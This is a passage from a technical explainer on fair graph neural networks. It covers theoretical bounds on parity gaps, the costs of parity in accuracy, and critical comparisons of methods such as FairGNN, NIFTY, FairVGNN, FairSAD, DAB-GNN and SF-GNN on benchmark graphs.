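The distance between group averages can shrink while gaps in other decisions grow. Li and colleagues also study how averaging over neighbours changes δ, and their method FairAdj adjusts edge weights on that basis. In the earlier imaginary network, averaging a feature over each person's friends brought the group averages closer together, which lowers the bound on link scores. It also made each person's group easier to guess, so the parity gap that a classifier could produce grew from 40 points to 70.

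*On Dyadic Fairness* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a critique of the paper by Li and colleagues, notes that equal link rates can hide unequal errors. Suppose there are 1,000 possible pairs within groups and 1,000 across them, with 50 real friendships in each set. A system that suggests the 50 real same-group friendships and 50 random cross-group pairs satisfies parity, but only two or three of its cross-group suggestions would be right. The critique also questions whether parity is always desirable, because members of marginalised communities may be looking for people who share their identity.

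### Two sources of bias in one bound

Li and colleagues' bound applies to the dot product, but link predictors normally pass the dot product through a sigmoid, which turns it into a probability. In October 2026, Kariotakis and Konar extended the analysis to these probabilities and to node classification and regression (predicting a number, such as income). Their bounds depend on both δ and the spread of the embeddings within each group.

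The spread matters because a sigmoid is curved, so a group's average prediction generally differs from the prediction at its average embedding. Two groups with the same average embedding can therefore have different average probabilities. The proof goes from one group's average prediction to the prediction at that group's average embedding, then to the prediction at the other group's average embedding, and then to the other group's average prediction. The distance δ limits the middle step, and the spread within the groups limits the other two.

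For classification into two classes, the gap between the groups' average probabilities is at most

(L/√2) · ( ‖W‖ · δ + 2 · maxₖ √tr(W Cₖ Wᵀ) ).

W contains the weights of the final layer, and Cₖ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings in group k. The square root measures how far a typical member's output is from the group's average before the output is converted to a probability. L is an upper limit on how fast the probability can change as that output changes, and it is 1/2 for the usual softmax function.

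For links between two groups, the gap in average probability is at most

L · Q · ‖Σ‖ · ( δ + (2α₀ + 1) √tr(C₀) + (2α₁ + 1) √tr(C₁) ),

where L is 1/4 for the sigmoid, and αₖ is the squared size of group k divided by the sum of the two squared sizes. For regression with a linear final layer, the bound is only ‖W‖ · δ. There is no curve in that case, so equal average embeddings give exactly equal average predictions.

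An earlier bound for classification, introduced with the attention network FairGAT, measures the spread by the largest deviation of any node and multiplies it by the square root of the number of nodes. On a graph of 60,000 nodes, that factor is about 245, so the bound would usually exceed 1, the largest possible gap. Kariotakis and Konar prove that their bound is never looser than this one when the graph has at least as many nodes as classes.

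The new bounds can still be loose, and they cover average predictions rather than decisions. The next table applies them to the same example, with two equal groups, a classifier that gives probability sigmoid(2x − 1), a link predictor that gives sigmoid(x · y), and a regression that predicts 2x − 1.

| Task | Bound on the gap | Actual gap in average predictions | Result after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
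| Classification | 1.00 | 0.12 | Accepts none of A and half of B |
| Link prediction | 0.50 | 0 | Every top-scoring pair is within B |
| Regression | 0 | 0 | Accepts none of A and half of B |

A difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so a bound of 1 is uninformative. The regression bound is exact, but a lender who approves everyone above a certain predicted income would recreate the 50-point gap. Kariotakis and Konar acknowledge that their classification bound applies to a "soft" version of the parity gap, but their experiments measure the gap in decisions, which can be much larger.

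Spread is also harmless in itself. If both groups' embeddings have the same wide distribution, the embedding is invariant and every classifier satisfies parity, even though the second term of the bound is large. Making the group averages equal and removing all the spread, by contrast, gives every node the same embedding. Kariotakis and Konar saw this when they penalised spread in link prediction. The gap reached zero only under a strong penalty, and by then the AUC had collapsed.

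Equal averages are still a useful target, because real embeddings are rarely as lopsided as the example. The theorem does not guarantee smaller parity gaps in decisions, but on four node classification graphs, the FairProp network, which equalises the averages between its layers, had a gap 5 to 33 times smaller than the same network without that correction.

### What parity costs in accuracy

Suppose 60 of every 100 people in group A would repay a loan and 40 of every 100 in group B would, so the groups' base rates are 0.6 and 0.4. A bank that satisfies parity must approve the same number per hundred in each group. If it approves 50, it is wrong about at least 10 people in each group. If it approves 60, it can be right about everyone in A but is wrong about at least 20 people in B.

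Zhao and Gordon prove the general rule. A group with base rate b and approval rate r has an error rate of at least |b − r|, because each mistake changes the number of approvals by only one person. Under exact parity, r is the same in both groups, and so

error in A + error in B ≥ |0.6 − r| + |0.4 − r| ≥ 0.2.

If two groups' base rates differ by 0.2 and parity holds exactly, their error rates must sum to at least 0.2, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.1 or more. When parity holds only approximately, the minimum sum is the difference between the base rates minus the parity gap. A gap of 0.05 would lower it from 0.2 to 0.15.

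The overall error rate can be low even when the error rate in a small group is high. If group B makes up a tenth of the applicants and the bank approves 60 out of every 100 in each group, the 20% error rate in B adds only 2 percentage points to the overall rate.

The theorem applies to every method that achieves parity, with or without an embedding. But an invariant embedding imposes the minimum error on every later task where the groups' base rates differ, whether or not parity is appropriate for that task. When the base rates are equal, the minimum is zero.

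Zhao and Gordon tested the effect on the Adult census records by predicting whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rate was 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 0.197. They trained a neural network with an adversary that was trained to predict gender from the network's last hidden layer, and varied the weight of the adversary's penalty. The fourth column shows their formula applied to the measured parity gaps.

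| Penalty weight | Parity gap | Sum of the two error rates | Minimum sum | Difference between the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 | 0.115 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 | 0.112 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 5 cut the parity gap by 83% and added 0.02 to the sum of the error rates. The network was already making many mistakes, so it could change which people it misclassified without making many more errors. The minimum matters most for classifiers that are otherwise nearly perfect. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 barely changed the gap but added much more error, which suggests that the stronger adversary mostly removed useful information.

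All these errors are measured against the recorded labels, which may reflect past discrimination, so ICLR Blog Track argues against calling this a trade-off between fairness and utility. The theorem still holds for such labels, but more error against them does not necessarily mean less utility.

Invariance can also help equalise error rates. Zhao and Gordon prove that the difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of the unpredictable part of the labels in both groups, the distance between the groups' embeddings, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. Invariance removes only the distance between the embeddings. In the example where people with a 1 repay in A and people with a 0 repay in B, the best rules are opposites, so a classifier that uses a perfectly invariant embedding can have an error rate of 0 in one group and 1 in the other. In the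 Adult experiment, the difference between error rates hardly changed.

### What no embedding can guarantee

Lechner and colleagues dispute the claim that a fair representation can "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier", a phrase from a 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues that started much of this research. They call the general attempt "basically a futile effort", but their theorems are more specific. Most concern a malicious user who may choose any classifier, so a guarantee must cover every classifier that the embedding allows.

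| Guarantee for every classifier that uses the embedding | Can an embedding provide it? |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity in one known population | Yes, if the embedding is invariant there |
| Demographic parity in every population | No, unless everyone has the same embedding |
| Equalised odds for one known task | Yes, if the designer has that task's labels |
| Equalised odds for every task | No, except for trivial embeddings |
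| Equalised odds for two different tasks, with perfect accuracy possible on both | Only if the groups succeed at equal rates in each task |
| Predictive parity for one known task | Only if the groups succeed at equal rates |

Demographic parity can fail when the population changes. Any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others will accept some people in one group and reject some in the other. If a bank branch receives applications only from those people, its parity gap is 100 percentage points, even if the embedding is perfectly invariant across the whole social network.

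Lechner and colleagues illustrate this with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The different group sizes would not break parity by themselves, since parity depends on the approval rate within each group. If the applicants were random samples of their groups, an invariant embedding would still give equal approval rates, apart from chance. The guarantee fails when different kinds of people apply from each group, for example when mostly well-connected women but all sorts of men ask for loans.

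The guarantee also weakens gradually. If the applicants' embeddings differ from those of their whole group by a total variation distance of at most 0.05 in each group, no classifier's parity gap can exceed 0.10. Lechner and colleagues leave such quantitative limits for further research, but this one follows from adding the two groups' shifts. An engineer could therefore still bound the gap by measuring how far the applicants differ from the population on which the embedding was fair.

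Equalised odds, which requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups, depends on the labels, so it can fail on a new task even when the population stays the same. Suppose an embedding allows perfect predictions of both who will repay a loan and who will finish a degree. A malicious user could then approve loans using the degree predictions. For the embedding to guarantee equalised odds, the degree classifier must satisfy it on loans, and the loan classifier must satisfy it on degrees. Lechner and colleagues show that these conditions can both hold only if the groups have equal success rates in each task. Their proof overlooks the trivial exception in which one label is the exact reverse of the other, such as repaying and defaulting.

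This theorem shows only that an embedding accurate enough for both tasks cannot prevent someone from misusing the prediction for one task to make decisions in the other. An honest user can still be fair. For example, a classifier that predicts repayment perfectly satisfies equalised odds on loans, whatever the base rates.

A classifier satisfies predictive parity if the people it accepts succeed at the same rate in both groups. No embedding can guarantee this when the groups' base rates differ, because a classifier can always accept everyone. The accepted people in each group then succeed at that group's base rate, which is 60% for one group and 40% for the other in the loan example.

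Whether removing information helps also depends on who uses the embedding. An extra feature can only create new ways for a malicious user to discriminate, while it can only add options for a user who wants to be fair. Lechner and colleagues show that for a user who cares only about accuracy, the same feature can help or harm. If a bank wrongly approves one person in group B and nobody in group A, a feature that corrects this mistake removes the gap between the groups. If the bank also wrongly approves one person in A, the same feature corrects only the mistake in B and creates a gap.

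*Fair Representation* (2021) draws a more positive conclusion from similar limits. It shows that a suitable representation can guarantee seven group fairness measures. The guarantee is exact when the known conflicts between the measures disappear, as they do when both groups succeed at the same rate, and approximate otherwise. But to guarantee equalised odds for a specific task, the designer needs that task's labels, and could use them to train the embeddings and the classifier together.

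## How is a graph neural network trained to classify nodes fairly?

A designer who knows the task can train the embeddings and the decisions together. In node classification, some nodes have labels, such as whether a borrower repaid, and the network predicts the labels of the rest. Message passing gives each node an embedding h, and a final layer turns it into a probability ŷ = σ(w·h), where w is a list of trained weights and σ is the sigmoid. Training lowers

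L = L_label + λ · L_fair.

L_label is the average of −log p over the labelled nodes, where p is the probability the model gives to a node's true label. The weight of the fairness term is λ.

Training on labels changes what information the embedding keeps. DeepWalk trains embeddings to predict which nodes appear near each other in random walks, so in a network with homophily the sensitive attribute is always useful. The label loss rewards only information that helps predict the label. If region predicts friendships but not repayment, a model trained on repayment gains nothing from region, although message passing may still mix it in. If region also predicts repayment, the label loss favours keeping it, and the fairness term has to counteract this.

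The fairness term can also act on the prediction. The embedding may then contain information about the sensitive attribute, as long as the final layer still treats the groups alike. This is easier than making the embedding invariant to the attribute, because only one classifier has to be fair.

### FairGNN: an adversary and a penalty on the predictions

Many people do not disclose their sensitive attributes. *Say No to the Discrimination*, which introduced FairGNN, cites a finding that only 14% of teenagers on Facebook made their complete profiles public. FairGNN therefore fills in the missing attributes before using them. It has four parts:

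1. The label classifier is an ordinary graph neural network, such as a GCN or GAT, with the label loss L_C.
2. The estimator is a separate GCN. It learns the attribute from the few users who disclosed it and predicts it for everyone else, which works because friends usually belong to the same group. Its loss is L_E.
3. The adversary is a linear classifier that guesses the attribute from the label classifier's embeddings. Its score L_A rises as its guesses improve.
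4. The covariance penalty is L_R = |Cov(ŝ, ŷ)|, where ŝ is the disclosed or estimated attribute and ŷ is the predicted probability.

With two groups, the covariance is a rescaled parity gap:

Cov(s, ŷ) = q(1 − q) · (average ŷ in group 1 − average ŷ in group 0),

where q is the share of nodes in group 1. In Pokec-z, one region has 1.84 times as many users as the other, so q(1 − q) is about 0.23. A difference of 10 percentage points between the average probabilities then gives a covariance of only 0.023. The penalty compares average probabilities, so the gap in final decisions can still be larger.

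The label classifier and the estimator are trained to lower, and the adversary to raise,

L_C + L_E + α L_R + β L_A.

The paper prints the last term as −β L_A. The minus sign is presumably a mistake, because with L_A as the paper defines it, it would reward the label classifier for helping the adversary. The paper also gives conflicting weights for the GAT version, with α = 2 and β = 0.1 in one passage and α = 0.1 and β = 2 in another, so anyone who rebuilds the method has to tune them again.

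Training can still correct unfairness when the estimated attributes contain errors. Suppose 90% of the people the estimator assigns to group A really belong to A, and 30% of the people it assigns to group B also belong to A. The gap between the estimated groups is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 times the gap between the real groups. If training removes the estimated gap, the real gap is also zero. If it leaves an estimated gap of 3 percentage points, the real gap is 5 points.

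This argument assumes that the estimator's mistakes are unrelated to the embeddings once we know a person's true group. The paper treats this as generally true because the two networks share no parameters. But both networks use the same features and friendships. Someone in A whose friends are mostly in B is likely to be wrongly estimated to be in B and to get an embedding that resembles those of B, so equal predictions across the estimated groups do not guarantee equal predictions across the real ones.

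The original experiments used two regional Pokec graphs, where the task was to predict a user's field of work and region was the sensitive attribute. Each graph had about 67,000 users, and training used 500 labels and 200 known regions per graph. A third graph linked 403 NBA players through Twitter. The task there was to predict whether a player earned more than the median salary, and the sensitive attribute was whether the player was American. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

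| Graph | Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | GCN | 70.2% | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Pokec-z | Compositional filters | 65.9% | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Pokec-z | FairGNN with GCN | 70.0% | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Pokec-z | FairGNN with GAT | 70.1% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 70.5% | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Pokec-n | Compositional filters | 64.8% | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Pokec-n | FairGNN with GCN | 70.1% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
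| NBA | GCN | 71.2% | 7.9 | 17.8 |
| NBA | Compositional filters | 66.0% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| NBA | FairGNN with GCN | 71.1% | 1.0 | 1.2 |

FairGNN removed about nine-tenths of the parity gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Bose and Hamilton's unsupervised filters lost four to six points of accuracy and left larger gaps. Part of that loss probably arises because the filters do not use node features, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of training on labels. The NBA result is also imprecise because the test set has about 200 players, of whom roughly 53 belong to the smaller nationality group. Changing the prediction for one of them moves that group's rate by almost two points.

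On Pokec-z, removing any one of the estimator, the adversary or the covariance penalty made the gap much larger. The estimator did not have to be very good. A plain neural network that ignored the graph estimated region with an AUC of 0.69, against 0.80 for the GCN estimator, but the final predictions were only slightly less fair.

### Why adversarial training is unstable

Later tests of FairGNN found smaller improvements. Zhu, Li and colleagues (*Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement*, 2024) and Lee, Shin and Kim (*Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing*, 2024) ran it on the Pokec graphs. The table gives parity gaps, with the standard deviation over five runs where the papers report it.

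| Test | Pokec-z, GCN | Pokec-z, FairGNN | Pokec-n, GCN | Pokec-n, FairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.5 | 9.6 ± 0.9 | 0.8 ± 0.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 3.91 ± 0.35 | 2.93 ± 2.83 | 2.83 ± 0.46 | 2.26 ± 1.19 |
| Lee and colleagues | 7.27 | 4.79 | 7.90 | 3.28 |

These are not exact replications. For example, Zhu and colleagues used a version of Pokec-z with 277 features per user, while the original has 59. Even so, FairGNN's parity gap varied widely across their five runs, averaging 2.93 with a standard deviation of 2.83. Because parity gaps cannot be negative, at least one run must have had a gap above 3.91, the average for a plain GCN with no fairness correction.

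Adversarial training can be unstable because two networks push the same quantity in opposite directions, so no single loss falls steadily. For example, suppose the model controls a number x and tries to lower x·y, while the adversary controls y and tries to raise x·y. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both update at the same time with a step size of 0.1, the model subtracts 0.1·y from x and the adversary adds 0.1·x to y. Each round moves the pair about 0.5% further from the balance point, and after 500 rounds they are about twelve times as far away as at the start.

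Something similar can happen with embeddings. Suppose one entry is positive for group A and negative for group B, and the adversary has learned this pattern. The model can fool the adversary by swapping the signs, even though the entry still reveals the group. The adversary then learns the new pattern, and the cycle can continue. Elazar and Goldberg saw a more extreme failure in text experiments, where training on the main task collapsed under a strong penalty.

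FairGNN guards against unstable adversarial training in two ways. The adversary trains on the estimator's probabilities instead of yes-or-no attributes, and the covariance penalty keeps working when the adversary fails. In October 2026, however, Kariotakis and Konar still listed this instability among the weaknesses of fair graph networks, along with the extensive tuning that any added fairness term requires.

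### NIFTY: the same embedding when the attribute changes

Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, proposed NIFTY, which trains for counterfactual fairness and stability at once, without an adversary. They observe that the two properties are similar. Counterfactual fairness means that switching a person's group should not change the decision, and stability means that small random changes to the data should not change it either.

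During training, NIFTY makes altered copies of the graph. In one kind of copy, it flips each node's sensitive attribute. In the other, it adds random noise to some of the other features and deletes some edges at random. The same network computes an embedding z for a node in the original graph and z̃ for the node's copy. The agreement term is

L_s = average of ½ [ D(t(z), z̃) + D(t(z̃), z) ],

where D is the cosine distance, which is small when two vectors point the same way, and t is one extra trained layer. Training treats the second vector in each pair as a constant, a technique from image models that helps to prevent the network from giving every node the same embedding. The full loss is (1 − λ) L_label + λ L_s, with λ = 0.6 in the main experiments.

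Each layer of the network has one weight matrix that multiplies the node's own embedding and another that multiplies the sum of its neighbours' embeddings. NIFTY also divides the first matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If that matrix could stretch a vector by a factor of 3 in one layer and 2 in the next, flipping an attribute coded as 0 or 1 could move the embedding by up to 6 without the division, but only up to 1 with it.

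The proof of this limit leaves out the neighbours. When a person's attribute flips, their friends' embeddings change in the first layer, and part of that change reaches the person's own embedding in the second. The limit is therefore exact only for a single layer. A distance of 1 can also be large enough to change a decision.

Agarwal and colleagues tested NIFTY with five network designs on the German, Bail and Credit graphs. They measured unfairness with the counterfactual unfairness score described earlier. They also measured instability, which here refers to the trained model rather than the training process, as the percentage of test nodes whose predicted label changes when random noise is added to their features. The table shows the results for GCN with and without NIFTY.

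| Graph | AUC | Unfairness | Instability | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 74.0 → 70.3 | 21.4% → 1.1% | 11.8% → 4.5% | 41.9 → 15.1 |
| Bail | 86.5 → 81.4 | 9.0% → 0.8% | 22.0% → 13.3% | 8.5 → 3.2 |
| Credit | 73.0 → 71.9 | 2.0% → 0.6% | 5.6% → 1.0% | 10.8 → 12.4 |

Across all five designs and three graphs, NIFTY cut unfairness by 92% and instability by 61% on average. Deleting the sensitive attribute's column would reduce unfairness to 0, so the 92% cut is less impressive than it looks. FairGNN does not take the attribute as an input, so Agarwal and colleagues entered "N/A" for its unfairness.

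The parity gap is a harder test, and NIFTY reduced it by 44% on average without targeting it directly. But the gap grew with GCN on Credit, and with GraphSAGE, another common design, it rose from 1.8 to 6.4 points on Bail. Agarwal and colleagues' claim that the gains come without a sacrifice in predictive performance holds for some combinations, such as GraphSAGE on Bail, where AUC rose by a point, but not for GCN on Bail, where it fell by five points. Weight normalisation accounts for much of that fall. The agreement term alone gave an AUC of 84.8 and unfairness of 1.6%, compared with 80.0 and 2.6% for normalisation alone.

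### FairVGNN: mask the features that leak

A designer could also delete every feature that correlates with the sensitive attribute, but message passing can change which features those are. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* deleted the four features most correlated with gender from the German dataset and trained a GCN on the rest. The parity gap fell from 35.2 points to 11.4 when the correlations were measured on the original features, and to 8.3 when they were measured after message passing. In the second case, the AUC also dropped from 74.1 to 72.8. On the Credit dataset, where message passing barely changes the correlations, the gap fell from 12.9 to 12.0 either way.

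FairVGNN, the method from the same paper, learns which features to mask by training a probability of keeping each one. In every pass through the data, it draws ten random masks from these probabilities and computes embeddings from each masked version of the data. An adversary guesses the attribute from the embeddings, and the mask generator adjusts the probabilities until the adversary's output is close to 0.5, which is a random guess. A penalty discourages masking more features than necessary. Because the adversary works on embeddings, the masks also account for features that reveal the attribute only after message passing.

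Adversarial training is unstable and may not remove all of the sensitive attribute, so FairVGNN also clamps each first-layer weight for feature j to the range ±ε·pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability that the mask keeps the feature. With ε = 0.1, a feature kept 90% of the time can have weights up to 0.09 in magnitude, and one kept 20% of the time only up to 0.02. Features likely to reveal the attribute therefore have little effect even when the mask keeps them.

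Clamping helped most on German, where removing it raised the GCN version's parity gap from 0.8 to 3.2. (The paper's main table lists 1.7 for the same clamped model.) On Credit, the gap was 5.0 with clamping and 9.1 without, but the standard deviation with clamping was 5.2, larger than the gap. On Bail, clamping made almost no difference.

FairVGNN's largest gains may come from approving nearly everyone. In the original German data, 700 of the 1,000 customers are good credit risks, and in Credit about 78% of cardholders did not default. A model that approved everyone would therefore have no parity gap and still have respectable accuracy and F1. Accuracy, F1 and the share of positive labels together determine how many people a model approves, so we can estimate approval rates from the published averages.

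| Graph | Model | Accuracy | F1 | Parity gap | Implied share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Approve everyone | 70.0% | 82.4 | 0 | 100% |
| German | GCN | 73.4% | 82.5 | 35.2 | 81% |
| German | FairVGNN | 70.2% | 82.1 | 1.7 | 97% |
| Credit | Approve everyone | 77.9% | 87.6 | 0 | 100% |
| Credit | GCN | 73.7% | 81.9 | 12.9 | 68% |
| Credit | FairVGNN | 78.0% | 87.1 | 5.0 | 92% |

On both graphs, FairVGNN became fairer largely by approving nearly everyone. On Credit, accuracy appeared to improve, but the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks people, fell from 73.9 to 71.3. On Bail, FairVGNN with GCN cut the parity gap only from 7.4 to 6.5 and left the equal opportunity gap at 5.0.

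### FairSAD: move the attribute into one part of the embedding

Zhu and colleagues object to deleting the sensitive attribute from the embedding, because useful information can be lost with it. If most dock workers in a social network live in one region, for example, a model that loses all trace of region also loses a good clue about who works at the docks. Their method, FairSAD, is designed to collect the attribute in one part of the embedding, so that weakening this part leaves the rest of the information intact.

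FairSAD splits each embedding of 16 numbers into four channels of four. For every link, a small neural network takes the features of both people as input and divides a total weight of 1 among the channels. Zhu and colleagues interpret these weights as the probabilities that different hidden causes, such as a shared region or a shared hobby, produced the link. Each channel then runs its own message passing with its own link weights. Two further loss terms keep the channels distinct. One penalises statistical dependence between channels, and the other falls as a linear classifier gets better at identifying which channel a piece of the embedding came from. Finally, a trained mask multiplies every entry c of the embedding. A penalty equal to the sum of |Cov(s, c)| over the masked entries, where s is group membership, trains the mask to shrink entries that differ between the groups.

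More than one channel can be related to the sensitive attribute even if the channels are fully independent, although Zhu and colleagues argue otherwise. Suppose one channel records whether a user is a student, another records whether the user lives in a city, and the two are independent. If group A consists of exactly the urban students, both channels help to identify the group. The covariance penalty, like MONET's projection, equalises only the groups' averages.

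The experiments separate the effects of the mask and the channels. The table gives parity gaps.

| Graph | GCN | Mask only | Channels only | FairSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 10.19 | 2.44 | 6.53 | 2.50 |
| Pokec-z | 3.91 | 1.90 | 4.16 | 0.97 |
| Pokec-n | 2.83 | 5.79 | 2.46 | 1.88 |

On Pokec-z, separating the channels did not improve fairness by itself, but it roughly halved the gap that remained after masking. On Credit, the mask accounted for all of the improvement in fairness. On Pokec-n, the mask made fairness worse unless the channels were separate. AUC on the two Pokec graphs stayed within 0.2 points of the GCN's, which supports the claim that FairSAD preserves useful information. The gap of 0.25 on German means little because the F1 score of 82.3 is almost exactly what a model that approves everyone would get.

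A fairness method can give inconsistent results even without an adversary that guesses the sensitive attribute. FairSAD has no such adversary, but its parity gap on the Bail dataset varied more than the GCN's. FairSAD's gap was 2.97 with a standard deviation of 2.22, while the GCN's was 9.18 with a standard deviation of 0.59.

### DAB-GNN: three embeddings for three kinds of bias

Lee and colleagues, who presented DAB-GNN at AAAI in 2025, distinguish three sources of unfairness. The groups may differ in their features, in their links, or in something that emerges only when message passing combines the two. Among the graphs they measured, the distance between the groups' features was 4.1 on the NBA graph but only 0.009 on Pokec-z, where 95% of links connect nodes in the same region. A method that treats both graphs alike may therefore correct the wrong source of unfairness.

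DAB-GNN computes three embeddings for each node:

- The attribute embedding ignores the real links. The program connects each node to the nodes with the most similar features and runs message passing on this new graph.
- The structure embedding uses the real links but replaces the features with random numbers that training can adjust.
- The interaction embedding, which Lee and colleagues call "potential bias", comes from passing the other two through a small neural network and then subtracting both from the output.

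The classifier receives all three side by side. Message passing deliberately strengthens each kind of bias within its own embedding, on the theory that a correction works better on a clear signal than on a mixture. Training then lowers

L_label + α L_group + β L_apart.

L_group is the sum, over the three embeddings, of the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' distributions. L_apart is the negative of the distances between the embeddings, so lowering it pushes them apart. L_apart does not guarantee that the embeddings contain different information, because adding 100 to every entry of one embedding would move it far from the others without changing the information it contains.

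Matching the groups within each embedding does not guarantee that the combination is fair either. In the earlier example of two features that always match in one group and always differ in the other, neither feature reveals the group on its own, but a classifier that uses both can tell the groups apart.

Lee and colleagues trained on half of the nodes. Each cell below gives accuracy and then the parity gap. The fifth column shows DAB-GNN without L_group.

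| Graph | GCN, three layers | FairGNN | NIFTY | DAB-GNN without L_group | DAB-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 83.7%, 8.13 | 84.5%, 6.64 | 79.9%, 3.69 | 91.6%, 3.30 | 90.0%, 0.73 |
| Pokec-z | 65.4%, 10.91 | 63.0%, 4.79 | 65.7%, 5.03 | 69.0%, 4.59 | 68.6%, 0.67 |
| Pokec-n | 65.3%, 17.19 | 63.6%, 3.28 | 67.9%, 1.20 | 66.8%, 4.05 | 67.2%, 0.71 |
| NBA | 58.7%, 32.83 | 60.8%, 6.39 | 63.3%, 9.82 | 69.1%, 9.50 | 71.4%, 1.12 |
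| Credit | 73.9%, 12.18 | 74.0%, 3.17 | 73.4%, 11.60 | 76.5%, 2.59 | 78.2%, 0.44 |

DAB-GNN had a parity gap of about one point or less on every graph. The Bail result is the most informative because DAB-GNN was also more accurate than the GCN. Most of the improvement on Bail comes from the architecture, since even without the group term DAB-GNN was eight points more accurate than the GCN and had less than half its gap. Adding the group term lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and cut the gap from 3.30 to 0.73. On Pokec-z, leaving out the interaction embedding raised the gap from 0.67 to 4.82, about as much as leaving out the group term, so the interaction embedding seems to matter there.

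Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The plain GCN reached only 58.7% accuracy on the NBA graph, while the GCN in the original FairGNN experiments reached 71.2% with fewer labels, which suggests that the baseline was poorly tuned. Judging by its accuracy and F1 on Credit, DAB-GNN predicts repayment for about 95% of cardholders. The main tables also don't report the spread across the five runs, and FairSAD is not among the ten rival methods.

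DAB-GNN may still have the instability of adversarial training. Lee and colleagues approximate the Wasserstein distance, and their settings include a gradient penalty, a technique from adversarial image generators. This suggests that a second network is trained to estimate the distance while the main network is trained to reduce it, which would also be adversarial training.

### SF-GNN: filter the edges and penalise the gap

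Two methods from 2026 use no adversary. Kariotakis and Konar built FairProp around a constraint inside the message-passing layers. They compared it with 18 other methods across three tasks and report that it had the lowest parity gap on node classification. SF-GNN, from *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, leaves the basic network unchanged and weakens some of the graph's edges.

Before training, SF-GNN marks an edge as prone to bias if it joins two people from the same group and either one of them has many links or the two share a neighbour. The reasoning is that well-connected people spread information about group membership widely, while triangles of linked people pass it around repeatedly. In each message-passing step, SF-GNN drops a marked edge with a set probability, such as 0.1, and otherwise multiplies its message by a factor such as 0.8. Unmarked edges keep their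 full weight. The loss includes a penalty for the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, and the weight of this penalty rises gradually over the first 100 passes through the data. The model needs the sensitive attribute during training but not when it makes predictions.

The next table compares SF-GNN with other methods in the same tests. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the parity gap, both averaged over ten runs. Income is a graph of 14,821 people from census records, with race as the sensitive attribute. FairGT is a fair graph transformer, a network in which nodes can exchange information even if no link connects them.

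| Graph | GCN | FairGNN | FairGT | SF-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 62.5%, 9.50 | 63.3%, 10.44 | 71.7%, 11.16 | 72.2%, 2.29 |
| German | 65.1%, 6.45 | 61.1%, 6.67 | 69.5%, 1.80 | 70.6%, 3.12 |
| Credit | 66.0%, 3.45 | 69.9%, 0.81 | 72.9%, 0.84 | 72.5%, 1.48 |
| Income | 63.8%, 14.68 | 45.6%, 2.65 | 75.8%, 3.04 | 74.6%, 3.38 |
| Pokec-n | 84.9%, 1.56 | 85.2%, 1.69 | 88.9%, 2.11 | 91.3%, 1.11 |

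SF-GNN had the highest accuracy on three graphs and the smallest fairness gap on two of them, NBA and Pokec-n. FairGT had higher accuracy and a smaller gap than SF-GNN on Credit and Income. The Pokec-n accuracies are about 20 points above those in other papers, so this experiment probably defined the labels differently.

The edge filter contributed little to fairness on most graphs. Without it, the parity gap was lower on German (1.74), Credit (1.06) and Income (2.88), and slightly higher on Pokec-n (1.42). The filter clearly helped only on NBA, the smallest graph, where it cut the gap from 9.20 to 2.29. The penalty on predictions mattered more, since removing it raised the gap to 8.91 on Credit and 21.84 on Income. A designer who needs parity for one known task should try this penalty first, because it takes one line of code and needs no second network.

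### One task, one set of labels

Every model in this section learns to predict one set of labels, which limits its use for other tasks. An embedding trained to predict someone's field of work may have lost information that a friend recommender needs. Its fairness may not carry over either, because a penalty on predictions of field of work doesn't prevent the same embedding from giving unequal predictions of income. A designer therefore needs a separate set of labels and a separate round of training for each task.

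FairGNN's fairness could partly carry over to other tasks, because its adversary acts on the embeddings. If the adversary worked perfectly, the embeddings would be independent of the sensitive attribute, and every later classifier that used only them would satisfy parity. But the adversary may fail, so FairGNN adds the covariance penalty, which covers only the original task. The paper describes its goal as fair node classification, not fair embeddings.

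Agarwal and colleagues prove a more general guarantee for NIFTY. If flipping a person's attribute leaves their embedding unchanged, it also leaves the decision of any later classifier unchanged, because the classifier receives the same input. In practice the embeddings before and after the flip are only similar, so a later classifier could still classify them differently. The guarantee also does not ensure parity between groups.

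Lee and colleagues note that DAB-GNN can learn another task, such as link prediction, if a designer replaces the label loss. This makes the method reusable, but not embeddings already trained for a different task. Their main experiments test only node classification.

One advantage of training for a single task is that the designer can measure the parity gap of the actual decisions, instead of relying on a probe that may miss information in the embedding. Another is that errors caused by enforcing parity affect only that task, whereas an invariant embedding would carry them into later tasks.

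The labels may record past discrimination. A parity penalty counteracts this because it does not use the labels, but its weight λ determines how closely the model still follows them. The benchmarks cannot show which value of λ is right, because they measure accuracy against the same labels.

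## How is a model trained to predict links fairly?

Like node classification, link prediction is a single known task, so a designer can build fairness into training in much the same way. But each outcome involves two people, so a fairness measure has to compare types of pairs.

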